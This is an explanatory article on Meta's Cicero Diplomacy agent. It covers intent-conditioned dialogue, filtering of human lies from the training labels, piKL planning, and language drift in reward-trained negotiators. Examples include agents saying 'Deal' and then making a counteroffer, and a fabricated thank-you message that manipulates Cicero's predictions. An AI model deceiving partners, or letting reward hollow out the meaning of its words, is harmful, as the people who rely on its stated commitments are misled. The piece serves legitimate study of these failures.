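# How Meta's Cicero kept its Diplomacy messages human-like: planned intents, supervised dialogue and message filters

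## The game, and why Cicero's language was not trained on reward

In 2022, Meta's AI research group built Cicero, a computer agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in private and then all move at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reported that Cicero finished in the top 10% of the regular players in an online league of humans. Computers had already beaten strong human players at chess, Go and poker, but talk has no value in those games. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game in ordinary English, and its human partners could always ally with somebody else if its messages stopped making sense.

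Winning and losing shaped Cicero's choice of moves, but the model that wrote its messages learned only to predict what human players had written. This split was partly due to the rules of Diplomacy and partly due to some earlier experiments that went wrong.

### The rules that matter

The board is a map of Europe in 1901, divided into 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers that count for scoring. The players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Each starts with three or four units (armies and fleets) and can have more by gaining supply centers.

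Each turn begins with players exchanging private one-on-one messages about anything they like, and no agreement is binding. Then each player writes one order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect simultaneously. A player's full set of orders is called an action. A unit may hold its place, move to a neighboring region, or support another unit that is holding or moving, and a fleet may also carry an army across water. There are no dice and every unit has the same strength, so when two sides contest a region, the side with more support gets it. If support is equal, nobody moves. Players may support each other's units, and most of their negotiation is about this support.

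In the usual notation, "A MUN - BUR" means that the army in Munich moves to Burgundy. An "S" marks support, so "A RUH S A MUN - BUR" means that the army in Ruhr supports that move.

The Cicero paper illustrates the agent with a bargain between Austria and Italy. Austria wants to get into Bohemia and Italy wants Bulgaria. Suppose that a German army is sitting in Bohemia and a Turkish army in Bulgaria, and that nobody else interferes. The two partners need these four orders:

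| Player | Own attack | Support for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | A VIE - BOH | A SER S A GRE - BUL |
| Italy | A GRE - BUL | A TYR S A VIE - BOH |

Each attack fails when it is one unit against one, but the partner's support makes it two against one and forces the defender to retreat. But Italy could accept the help from Serbia, take Bulgaria, and order its own army in Tyrolia to hold. Austria would find out only when the orders appeared. A misunderstanding does as much damage as a lie, because a support order must match the other unit's move exactly. If a garbled message leads Italy to support the army in Vienna in staying where it is, Austria's attack still fails.

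A player who reaches 18 supply centers wins outright and takes the whole score. Most games end before that, and Cicero's games stopped after the game year 1908. They used sum-of-squares scoring, in which a player $i$ with $C_i$ centers receives

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centers, the squares are 289, 100 and 49, and the players score 66.0%, 22.8% and 11.2%. The leader holds half the centers but takes about two thirds of the score, so the rule favors large positions. An even share among seven players is 1/7, about 14.3%.

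### Imitation and reward

A language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To produce a message, a program draws a word from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The network's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts them so that text people really wrote becomes more probable. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, give the loss for one message $y$ in a context $x$ as

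$$L = -\sum_k \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}),$$

where $y_k$ is the $k$-th word piece and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. A word to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to winning. Researchers often report the average loss as perplexity: a perplexity of 5 means that the predictions are as uncertain as an even pick among five words.

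Reinforcement learning needs no human examples. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the choices that preceded a high reward more probable. In a negotiation, training reinforces the words that came before a good deal, whatever they mean to a human reader. In self-play, the agent practices against copies of itself.

### What reward did to the words

An early warning about training language on reward came from the same company. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private point values for the items, totaling 10, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. A model that imitated these conversations wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the team trained it further, using its negotiating score as the reward.

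When Lewis and colleagues let both negotiating models learn, the models' language diverged from human language. To limit this, they froze the partner model and inserted one imitation update after every four reward updates. Perplexity on human messages still rose slightly, from 5.47 to 5.86, but they note that this may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

They also tried "rollouts", in which the agent samples ten possible messages, simulates how the conversation might continue after each, and sends the one with the highest expected score. The table gives average points, with the agent's score listed first and failed negotiations counted as zero.

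| Agent | Against the imitation model | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 vs. 5.5 | 4.7 vs. 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 vs. 4.2 | 4.3 vs. 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 vs. 5.1 | 5.2 vs. 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward training with rollouts | 8.3 vs. 4.2 | 4.6 vs. 4.2 | 57.2% |

Agents trained on reward scored very well against a simulated partner (first column) but rather poorly against people (second column). Tactics such as rephrasing the same demand turn after turn worked on the simulated partner, but people walked away. Some messages from the agent in the last row opened with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counteroffer, so the agent was still writing English but no longer using "deal" to mean agreement. The agent with the highest average against people, 5.2, had a language model trained only to imitate humans, and used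 the score only to choose among its messages. The margins are small, but Cicero ended up with a similar arrangement.

In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) studied change of meaning in isolation. In their simplest case, an instructor program observes a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and an executor program presses a button. The reward depends only on the shape and the button, not on the message, so the programs can earn full reward using either English or English with the colors swapped.

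Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the message English calls for, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor presses the button the message names. Reward training moves them at the rates

$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt} = \theta_E - \tfrac12, \qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt} = \theta_I - \tfrac12.$$

If $\theta_I$ and $\theta_E$ start with a sum below 1, the executor ends at $\theta_E = 0$, pressing blue whenever the message is "push red". For example, an executor that mostly follows English might start at 0.6 and a poor instructor at 0.3. Doing the opposite of the message earns the executor more reward, so $\theta_E$ falls at a rate of 0.2 while $\theta_I$ rises at 0.1. Since $\theta_E$ crosses one half before $\theta_I$ does, both then move toward the swapped code.

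Something similar happened in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which one program, the instructor, sends messages telling another, the executor, how to direct an army. Both programs first imitated human players, then trained together on wins and losses. Their win rate against scripted opponents rose from 30.3% to 65.7%, but the meanings of some unit names shifted, "swordman" most of all. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so an executor that built spearmen when told to build swordmen won more often, and training reinforced the misreading. The instructor could choose only among 500 sentences that people had written, so every message stayed good English and a grammar check would not have detected the shift.

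Jacob and colleagues reduced the problem, but did not eliminate it, by sharing one executor among instructors for several variants of the game. Their measure of mismatch between the unit named and the unit built fell by a third, from 2.98 to 1.98.

These problems are known as language drift. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, describe it as a slow loss of syntax and meaning in dialogue agents that train only to complete a task. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports that adding a bonus for text that a language model rates as probable helped somewhat but did not preserve meaning. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), training a captioning model on reward did the most damage to sentence structure. Methods that left the model unchanged and only re-ranked its captions preserved meaning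 best. This was partly by construction, since the ranking uses the model's own probabilities, but these methods also did well on the other measures.

Drift is still a problem. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes nonstandard and occasionally illegible wording in leading language models after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The usual explanation is that imitation keeps text close to human usage, but a reward for the final answer does not constrain the wording of the reasoning before it.

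The Cicero paper cites the 2017 and 2021 experiments as cases in which self-play produced uninterpretable language, which slightly overstates the evidence. The experiments most clearly show language that reads well but whose words have lost their usual meaning. That may be a worse fault for an agent whose allies must match its orders exactly.

### Self-play among several people

Diplomacy is difficult even without conversation. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play no-press Diplomacy, the variant without communication, using self-play and no human data. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical correction for chance. This kind of success has a theoretical basis, since in a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's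 loss, suitable self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

With seven players, that guarantee no longer holds. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an older agent that drew on human games, scored 11.0%, below the even share of 14.3%. But a lone SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Two DORAs from separate training runs also did badly against each other, at 7.5% and 3.2%. So DORA was not a weak player, but it seems to have settled on conventions about who attacks and who supports that outsiders did not share.

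The test with people came a year later. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, ran 200 games, each with one agent and six humans. DORA averaged 13% over 50 games and came 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games. Given the margin of error, this is about average, but much weaker than its one-on-one play, in which it beat top players. Agents that started from human data also moved away from human play when nothing restrained them during training. Two agents averaged 26% and 27% with a penalty for departing from human moves, which is the idea behind Cicero's planning algorithm, piKL.

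Conventions about moves are few enough that an agent could find them by chance. But the same paper argues that an agent learning from scratch by self-play with a free-form message channel would almost certainly not arrive at English.

### Where the reward went

Cicero's builders therefore trained its parts separately. They used self-play reinforcement learning to train a value function, which estimates each player's expected final score from a board position, and a policy, which gives a probability distribution over actions. Both take the board and recent orders as input, but not messages. The dialogue model is a separate network of 2.7 billion parameters. It started as a general model of internet text, and the team trained it further by maximum likelihood on messages from 40,408 human games. They never used a reward gradient from wins, losses or captured supply centers to update its parameters.

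Drift was not the only consideration. The Cicero paper also points out that simulating conversations during reinforcement learning would have been extremely expensive.

Cicero's language model learned what words mean without reward, but reward still influenced what Cicero wrote. The planner used the reward-trained models to decide which moves a message should propose, and one filter rejected messages that lowered Cicero's expected score. Some influence from reward was necessary because there is no reason to expect a model that only imitates human messages to negotiate better than the people who wrote them.

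During play, Cicero first predicts what the other players will do, given the board and the conversations so far. It then picks an action for itself and one for the player it is writing to. These planned actions are the intent. The dialogue model writes candidate messages to fit the intent, and filters reject those that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much. Cicero sends a message that passes, and it plans again whenever it sends or receives a message. When the conversations end, it plays the action it last planned for itself.

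## Labelling human messages with plans and training the message writer

To learn how to put a plan into words, the dialogue model needed examples of human messages paired with the plans behind them. Meta had 12.9 million messages from webDiplomacy.net, where people play Diplomacy online, along with the orders that followed them. But players had not recorded what they wanted their messages to achieve, so the team had to infer a plan for every message automatically. The plans had to match the messages closely. Otherwise, the dialogue model would not learn to use the plans, and the planner could not steer it during a game.

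### Earlier ways of separating plan from wording

Keskar, McCann and colleagues had already used the basic technique in *CTRL* (2019). They trained a language model on texts that each began with a control code, a label for the kind of text that follows. A user could then choose the code. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a horror scene under the code "Horror" and a customer review with a rating of 4.0 under "Reviews". These codes were easy to obtain because they came from facts such as the web address or collection where the text was found. A Diplomacy message comes with a sender, a recipient and a time, but no label for its purpose.

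Earlier negotiation researchers had extracted labels from the messages themselves. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) used hand-written rules to reduce each message in haggling over second-hand goods to a short code such as "propose(price=150)". One model learned to choose the next code, and a separate component looked up a human-written sentence to fit it.

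This allowed them to train the choice of code on reward without training the wording on it too. People who chatted with the programs rated how human they seemed, from 1 to 5. When He and colleagues trained a word-by-word model to get the best price, its rating fell from 3.0 to 1.7, and three sentences made up 81.6% of what it wrote. With the same reward applied to codes, the rating fell only from 3.3 to 2.8, so separating the plan from the wording helped protect the language. It did not prevent a bad strategy, however. Both programs learned to insist on their price, and only 31% and 22% of their conversations ended in a deal.

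*Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) is the closest precursor. It used the game of books, hats and balls from *Deal or No Deal?* and no hand-written rules. (Mike Lewis later worked on Cicero.) The program sorted messages into 50 groups by what tended to happen next, so "i want the hat" landed in the same group as an offer to give up everything except the hat. A real deal followed only the last message of each conversation, so for every earlier message a classifier estimated which deal the players would reach if the conversation stopped there.

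Yarats and Lewis then applied reward only to the component that chose a group. Against people, this raised the average score from 5.42 to 6.26, while the rating for language quality fell from 3.68 to 3.60. In a separate analysis, the program repeated itself in 1% of conversations, compared with 12% when they applied reward to the whole model.

Cicero's builders also labelled messages by asking what would happen if the conversation stopped. But they used the orders themselves as labels, which a planner can both take as input and produce, instead of 50 unnamed groups.

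### What an intent is

Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the most likely set of actions that the sender and recipient will take if no further dialogue occurs after the message arrives. For a message $y$ from player A to player B in context $x$, this amounts to

$$z = \arg\max_{(a_A,\,a_B)} P(a_A, a_B \mid x, y, \text{no further messages}),$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the two players' orders for the current turn and the next few, up to and including the next turn in which units move. For a message in the fall, that covers the winter, when players add or remove units, and the following spring.

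For the bargain between Austria and Italy over Bohemia and Bulgaria, the intent contains the two attacks, the two supports and orders for all the two players' other units. A request, a promise and a report of orders already entered can all have the same intent, because the definition depends only on what the two players will probably do. Small talk also has an intent, which is whatever the players would have done anyway.

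Brown and colleagues give two reasons for using actions. The planner already compares actions by expected score, so it can pick a proposal that is good for both sides and pass it to the dialogue model. The dialogue model also no longer has to work out which moves are legal or sensible, so it makes fewer mistakes about them.

The team considered richer intents that would have specified which of the planned orders a message should focus on, what a third player was going to do, or what tone to take. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that such intents are harder to infer from human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to take the language model outside the range of its training examples. Tone, for example, is hard to choose because the planner estimates the score that follows from a set of orders, which gives it no basis for preferring a warm message to a curt one. An unusual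 combination of tone, topic and orders might also match very few human messages, and a language model is least reliable where it has few examples. The simpler definition of intent left Cicero with little control over questions and explanations.

### Why the moves actually played are poor labels

Every game's record includes the orders that a message's sender and recipient went on to play. These orders are the obvious label for the message, but Bakhtin and colleagues point out that they can differ from its content for two reasons.

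One problem is that players lie. If Italy agreed to that bargain and then held in Tyrolia, labelling its message with the orders it played would pair a promise of support with a plan to hold. A dialogue model trained on many such pairs would sometimes write a false promise when Cicero's planner gave it a plan to hold.

The other is that players change their minds as they talk. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, England asks whether France would like the fleet in the North Sea to support Belgium. France declines because its unit in Belgium is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. In the paper's shorthand, which omits unit types, the orders played are "NTH S BEL - HOL" for England and "BEL - HOL" for France. These orders fit England's last message but not its first, which offered to help the French unit stay in Belgium.

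### Inferring better labels

The team trained a separate network, the intent model, to predict a player's orders from the board, past orders and conversations. They built it from BART-large, a general text model much smaller than the dialogue model, and it output its predictions as text in the usual notation.

The intent model also learned from the moves that people played. It predicted the orders that usually follow a given kind of message, so an occasional lie had little effect as long as most players did what they had said. The team then made three changes to bring the model's predictions closer to the messages.

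First, they removed the turns in which somebody had probably lied. Nobody had marked the lies, but players who have been cheated tend to complain. The team wrote a set $M$ of accusations, such as "you lied to me last turn", and used a dialogue model trained without intents to estimate how likely each accusation was at the start of the next turn. The lie score of a turn is

$$L(s_t, D_t) = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t).$$

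Here $D_t$ is the dialogue of turn $t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the position after the orders have taken effect, and $P_{i \to j}(m \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that player $i$ sends message $m$ to player $j$. Because the score is a maximum, one player with good grounds for complaint is enough to give a turn a high score. The scores are presumably tiny, since any exact sentence is improbable, but the team only needed them to rank the turns. It dropped the 5% with the highest scores.

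The score detects broken commitments, where a player states a move and then does not make it. It cannot distinguish a lie from an honest change of plan or a mistake in entering orders, because all three can provoke the same complaint. This matters little for labeling, since any mismatch between words and orders makes a bad training example. The score probably missed lies that the victim could not have noticed.

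Second, the team gave the intent model only the dialogue up to and including the message it was labeling, so later changes of plan could not affect the label. To predict the sender's orders, the model received all of the sender's conversations. To predict the recipient's orders, it received only the conversation between the two players, as if the recipient were coordinating with nobody else.

Third, the team added a made-up agreement. When a conversation breaks off after a question, it is unclear whether the other player will go along with what was proposed, and the intent model might predict that they won't. The team therefore inserted two messages after the one they were labeling, in which each player told the other "I've entered those orders," so that the intent model would treat the proposal as settled.

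England's opening question to France shows the combined effect of these changes. The intent model received the conversation up to that question, followed by the two invented confirmations, but not France's refusal or the plan for Holland. Those messages read most naturally as an agreement to England's offer, so the label was "NTH S BEL" for England and "BEL H" for France, where "H" means hold. The label for England's final message was "NTH S BEL - HOL" for England and "BEL - HOL" for France. That label would have been the same if England had then broken its word and sent the fleet elsewhere, because the intent model had no access to the orders England played.

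To check the labels, members of the team read 194 messages and wrote down the orders each one mentioned. For example, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" became "A MUN - BUR". They then counted how often the intent model's prediction contained those orders. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above, and the last column converts the percentages into approximate numbers of messages.

| Version of the intent model | Predictions containing the orders | Messages missed |
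|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% | 45 |
| Started from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue | 87% | 25 |
| Added the agreement messages | 93% | 14 |
| Removed turns with high lie scores | 97% | 6 |

The largest gain came from starting with a network that had already learned how Diplomacy players write. Removing the likely lies fixed about eight messages out of 194, a useful improvement but a small sample. The table has no row for the orders actually played, so the test does not measure how much worse those labels would have been. The test is also lenient, since a prediction passed if it contained the orders in the message, whatever it predicted for the other units.

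### The lies stayed in the dialogue data

Cicero's dialogue model learned from all the messages except 20,563 that the team held back for validation, so its training data included plenty of lies. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) says the team "explicitly excluded deceptive training data", but Brown and colleagues describe that exclusion as a step in training the intent model.

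The labelling changed the plan attached to the human messages. Ideally, Italy's false promise to support the attack on Bohemia would appear with a label in which Italy does support it. The message is then a good example of how to express a plan to give support, and the dialogue model gets no information that Italy went on to do something else. This fits a remark by Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* that the language model had to "overcome the density of human lying in the training data".

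Training on these labels taught the dialogue model to write messages that matched whatever plan it was given, even a false one. Cicero's honesty therefore also depended on the planner supplying the action Cicero intended to play.

### Training the dialogue model

The games with conversation came from a larger set of 125,261. WebDiplomacy removed personal information automatically before handing the games over, and checked its method against 100 games redacted by hand. Brown and colleagues said that they would not publish the messages, but Meta invited researchers to apply for access in its announcement, *CICERO* (2022). Meta later gave access to more than 40,000 games for *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a study of how to detect deception in negotiations.

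The dialogue model began as R2C2, a network trained to restore deliberately damaged passages of internet text. It has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The team doubled its maximum input length to 2,048 word pieces and added 109 special symbols for the names of countries, regions and other common terms. Training took 100,000 steps on 256 graphics processors.

The objective was the same maximum-likelihood loss as before, with the intent $z$ added to what the model sees:

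$$L = -\sum_k \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}, z).$$

This loss has the same form as the one Keskar and colleagues used for their control codes. During training $z$ came from the intent model, and during a game it came mostly from the planner. The network learns to use $z$ only to the extent that $z$ helps it predict the words of the human message, which is why the team put so much work into accurate labels.

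The rest of the input, $x$, was a long piece of text containing:

- the sender's conversations with all six other players
- the current position, recent orders and any votes for a draw
- the settings of the game, such as the length of a turn and the scoring system
- the sender, the turn and the number of seconds since the last message
- the sender's skill rating, from 1 to 5

When all this exceeded 2,048 word pieces, the program cut it short, so parts of a long conversation could drop out of view.

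Brown and colleagues give a sample of the format with invented dialogue. In the fall of 1902, Turkey asks Austria to support its fleet's move from the Aegean Sea into the Ionian Sea. The intent lists five orders for Austria and four for Turkey, followed by Austria's winter build and both players' orders for the next spring. The message is about only two of these orders, Turkey's move and Austria's support for it. The dialogue model had to learn from examples like this which part of a plan a person would bring up and how to phrase it.

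The skill rating worked as a second control code. The team calculated ratings from players' results and divided them into five groups of roughly equal size, so that a 5 meant roughly the top 20%. For training, the team labelled each message with its writer's rating. During play, the program always entered a 5 so that the model would write like the stronger players.

Cicero wrote its messages using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. At each step, this method keeps the smallest group of most probable word pieces whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and draws the next piece from that group. If four possible continuations have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, it keeps the first three and discards the last. This allows variety but excludes the many unlikely words, any one of which could spoil a sentence. Cicero also blocked the symbols that stood for redacted personal details.

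Opening messages were a particular problem because the quality of the human messages varied a lot and, at the start of a game, there was no conversation for the model to continue in the same style. Diplomacy experts wrote a set of good opening messages. Before writing its first message of a game, Cicero picked two of these and inserted them into the history as if it had already sent them to other players. In one of the expert-written messages, Austria tells Germany that it is happy to keep Tyrolia and Bohemia free of troops. Cicero's new message tended to pick up the style of the examples, while the intent still determined its substance. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, judges preferred the version written with the examples in 73% of cases.

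### How much the intents helped

Bakhtin and colleagues show the effect of intents with three plans for England in the same position. In one, England planned to land an army in Belgium with French and German support, and the model generated a message politely asking France to support the move. In another, England planned to help France into Belgium, and the model generated a message offering to support France's move.

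Another plan was for England to land an army in Norway and send a fleet into the Barents Sea, an aggressive move against Russia. The message to Germany mentioned both moves. The message to Russia was only a question about whether Russia had a problem with an English army in Norway. The model generated the identical message to Russia under the plan to help France. The intent kept the messages compatible with the plan but did not determine how much of the plan they revealed.

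In a more systematic test, the team compared the finished model with two simpler versions. The first was given the board and other game information but no intent, and the second was given only the dialogue. Two expert players judged unfiltered messages from each version in 126 situations. For each message, they assessed whether it was consistent with the position, whether it was consistent with the agent's plan, and whether it was of high quality compared with what an average human would write. The last column gives perplexity on the human messages in the validation set, where lower is better.

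| Version | Consistent with position | Consistent with plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| With game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| With game state and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

Information about the game did the most to keep messages consistent with the position, and adding the intent made only four more of the 126 messages consistent. The intent had a larger effect on consistency with the plan, which it was meant to improve, raising the number of consistent messages from 105 to 117.

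High-quality messages rose from 37 to 47. Assuming the ratings are independent samples, that difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The gain in consistency with the plan is about 2.4 standard errors and seems less likely to be due to chance. Even with the full model, little more than a third of messages were high quality, and about one in eight contradicted the position.

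The raters co-wrote the Cicero paper and chose the 126 situations themselves because they found them interesting. They knew that a model had written every message, but not which version. Hiding the versions makes the comparison between rows fairly reliable. The absolute percentages are less reliable because they depend on the situations chosen and on the raters' idea of an average human message.

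Adding the intent improved perplexity, reducing the average loss by about 0.03 nats per word piece (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). This was around three times the reduction from adding the game state. But the intent model had read each message before labeling it, so the label revealed part of what the dialogue model had to predict. The lower perplexity is good evidence that the dialogue model used its labels, though it does not mean the model could predict people's messages that well in a live game, where nobody has seen the next message yet.

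The team never tested a version without intents in games against people. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in December 2022, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, called control through intents "critical to this research". They said that a model without intents would probably have frustrated human players, who would then have been unlikely to cooperate with it, and that players would quickly have recognized it as a machine. The ratings make this plausible.

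## Choosing the plan that each message expresses

The dialogue model could express almost any plan, so what Cicero said depended heavily on the plans the model was given. During a game, most of each plan came from the planner, which compared orders by expected score. Game reward shaped Cicero's messages mainly through these plans.

A plan chosen only for its score would often be useless because no human partner would go along with it. If the plan instead copies human habits, other players can manipulate it.

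### Why imitation alone was exploitable

Cicero had a network that predicted every player's orders from the board and the conversations Cicero could see. It learned only by imitating human games, and its predictions served as the anchor policy. The simplest planner would have played whatever orders this network predicted a human would play.

Such a planner would have been rather weak. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that programs trained to imitate strong chess players usually play worse than those players, probably because imitation does not capture their planning.

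It would also have treated events that never happened as real. Brown and colleagues show a position in which the network gives about 94% probability to England convoying an army to Norway, a natural continuation of its opening. Russia would much prefer the army to go to Belgium. When the researchers add a message from Russia to England saying "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", the network gives 85% probability to a convoy to Belgium, although England never agreed to one.

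They explain that people rarely send such a message without a real agreement. In human games, the agreement causes both the thanks and the convoy. The network learned only that the two go together, so a false thank-you worked almost as well as a real promise.

### Expected score with a penalty for unusual play

Cicero's planning algorithm, piKL, starts from the anchor policy and moves away from it only where the gain in score is large enough. It assumes that each player $i$ picks a policy $\pi_i$ to maximize

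$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected score when the others follow the policies $\pi_{-i}$, and $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy. The KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)},$$

which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as $\pi_i$ favors actions that people would seldom choose. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of that departure. If $Q_i(a)$ is the expected score of action $a$, the best policy gives it the probability

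$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{\tau_i(a)\, e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau_i(b)\, e^{Q_i(b)/\lambda}}.$$

Suppose a player has a cautious action, which the anchor policy gives probability 0.8, and a bold one with probability 0.2. The cautious action's expected score is 0.10 of the total, and the bold one's is 0.16. Each additional $\lambda$ of expected score multiplies an action's odds by $e$, about 2.7. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the difference of 0.06 is only a fifth of $\lambda$, so the bold action's probability rises from 0.20 to about 0.23. At $\lambda = 0.03$, the difference is twice $\lambda$, and the probability rises to 0.65.

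The table compares that policy with the two extremes, at $\lambda = 0.03$.

| Policy | Probability of the bold action | Expected score | KL divergence (nats) | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the anchor | 0.20 | 0.112 | 0 | 0.112 |
| piKL | 0.65 | 0.139 | 0.47 | 0.125 |
| Always bold | 1.00 | 0.160 | 1.61 | 0.112 |

In a real turn, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, so piKL works in rounds. In each round, it estimates how well each action has done against the other players' policies so far, applies the formula, and averages the result into its running prediction. Jacob and colleagues proved that the averaged policy's divergence from the anchor has an upper limit proportional to $1/\lambda$. With a maximum score of 1 and $\lambda = 0.03$, that limit is about 33 nats, far above the 0.47 in the example.

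In experiments on Diplomacy without messages, piKL with a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$ predicted human orders about as accurately as imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much as imitation when playing against six imitators. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it played slightly better than a search with no penalty and predicted human orders better too. A mild penalty therefore did not weaken play, but the stronger penalty needed to match imitation's accuracy reduced the gain in strength.

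The penalty applies to orders only. Nothing in piKL measures whether a sentence sounds human.

### Predicting the other players

Most turns offer far too many actions to compare. For each player, the program drew 30 samples from the anchor policy and added 30 actions favored by a policy trained in self-play, which does not read messages. These additions included some good moves that people seldom think of. The program then kept the 35 actions that the anchor policy rated most probable. For Cicero and the player it was writing to, it also added an action that a human might bring up at that point in the conversation.

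Cicero then made a separate prediction for each of the other six players. Diplomacy conversations are private, and a single calculation for all seven players would have let each player's predicted actions depend on conversations that player had not seen. If Cicero is Italy and discusses a move to Venice with Austria, the prediction for France should not change. So Cicero ran piKL for itself and one other player at a time, using an anchor policy based on their shared conversation. In each of 256 rounds, it sampled an action for both of them, filled in plausible orders for the remaining five from the self-play policy, worked out the resulting position and used the value function to evaluate it.

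This calculation used a variant called DiL-piKL, in which $\lambda$ varies. Bakhtin and colleagues, who introduced it for the game without messages, suggest thinking of each $\lambda$ as a type of player. The higher a player's $\lambda$, the more closely they follow what people usually do instead of looking for the best move. Cicero drew $\lambda$ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. In the example with the bold and cautious actions, averaging over these six types gives the bold action a probability of about 0.70 if the actions' values are held fixed.

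The team multiplied these numbers by 10 on the first turn, so that openings would be as varied as human ones. It also scaled them with the uncertainty of the position, to about twice their normal size when the spread of possible outcomes was twice what is typical at the start of a game. This adjustment came from an informal impression that people pay less attention to small differences in value when the outcome is very uncertain.

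Conversation affects all of this through the anchor policy. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero is France, fighting England, and has just proposed a truce. They tried three replies:

- England agrees and asks France to pull back its fleet. Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England will withdraw too, so it pulls back the fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.
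- England answers that it cannot trust France. Cicero now expects an attack with about 90% probability, sends its fleet against Edinburgh and leaves its armies on the coast.
- England agrees, but only if France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

When another player promises an action, the anchor policy makes that action more probable, and piKL then makes it less probable if the player would gain by doing something else. No part of the planner labels a message as true or false. This approach is sensible in a game where anyone may break a promise, but it depends on the value function correctly estimating what the other player would gain.

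### Choosing Cicero's own action

Predicting each of the six other players separately does not predict the whole board, because players can coordinate their moves. France and Germany might have privately agreed on one of two moves, France into Ruhr or France into Munich, with Germany supporting it. If Cicero assigns equal probability to each and treats the two players as independent, Germany supports a move that France is not making in half of the simulated turns.

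To correct this, the program sampled 1,000 combinations of orders and reweighted them. It divided each combination's probability under the self-play policy for all players jointly by its probability if each player acted independently. For example, if the joint policy gave each matching pair of orders a probability of 45% and each mismatched pair 5%, while independent play gave every pair 25%, each matching pair would have a weight of 1.8 and each mismatched pair a weight of 0.2.

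Cicero then chose the single action with the highest value of

$$u_i(a, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a), \qquad \lambda = 0.003.$$

This $\lambda$ is small, so Cicero expected fairly human behavior from other people but allowed itself to depart from it considerably. The same combination had worked well without messages. Bakhtin and colleagues report that when three experts judged anonymized games from the earlier tournament, each named one of the two agents built this way as the player they would most like to cooperate with.

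Suppose Russia's false thank-you leaves the convoy to Norway with a probability of only 1% in the anchor policy, against 85% for Belgium. Under the formula, the penalty for choosing Norway is then $0.003 \times \log 85$, or about 0.013, so Cicero will still send the army there if that is worth at least 1.3 percentage points more of the total score. Where two moves are worth nearly the same, the anchor policy decides between them, and a false message could still change the choice. Brown and colleagues' claim that planning eliminates the weakness therefore seems too strong.

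### Choosing what to ask of the recipient

After choosing its own action, Cicero needed to choose one for the player it was writing to. This half of the intent is a proposal. If Cicero proposed only what it expected the other player to do anyway, it would never try to change anyone's mind, but it would make absurd requests if it proposed whatever suited it best.

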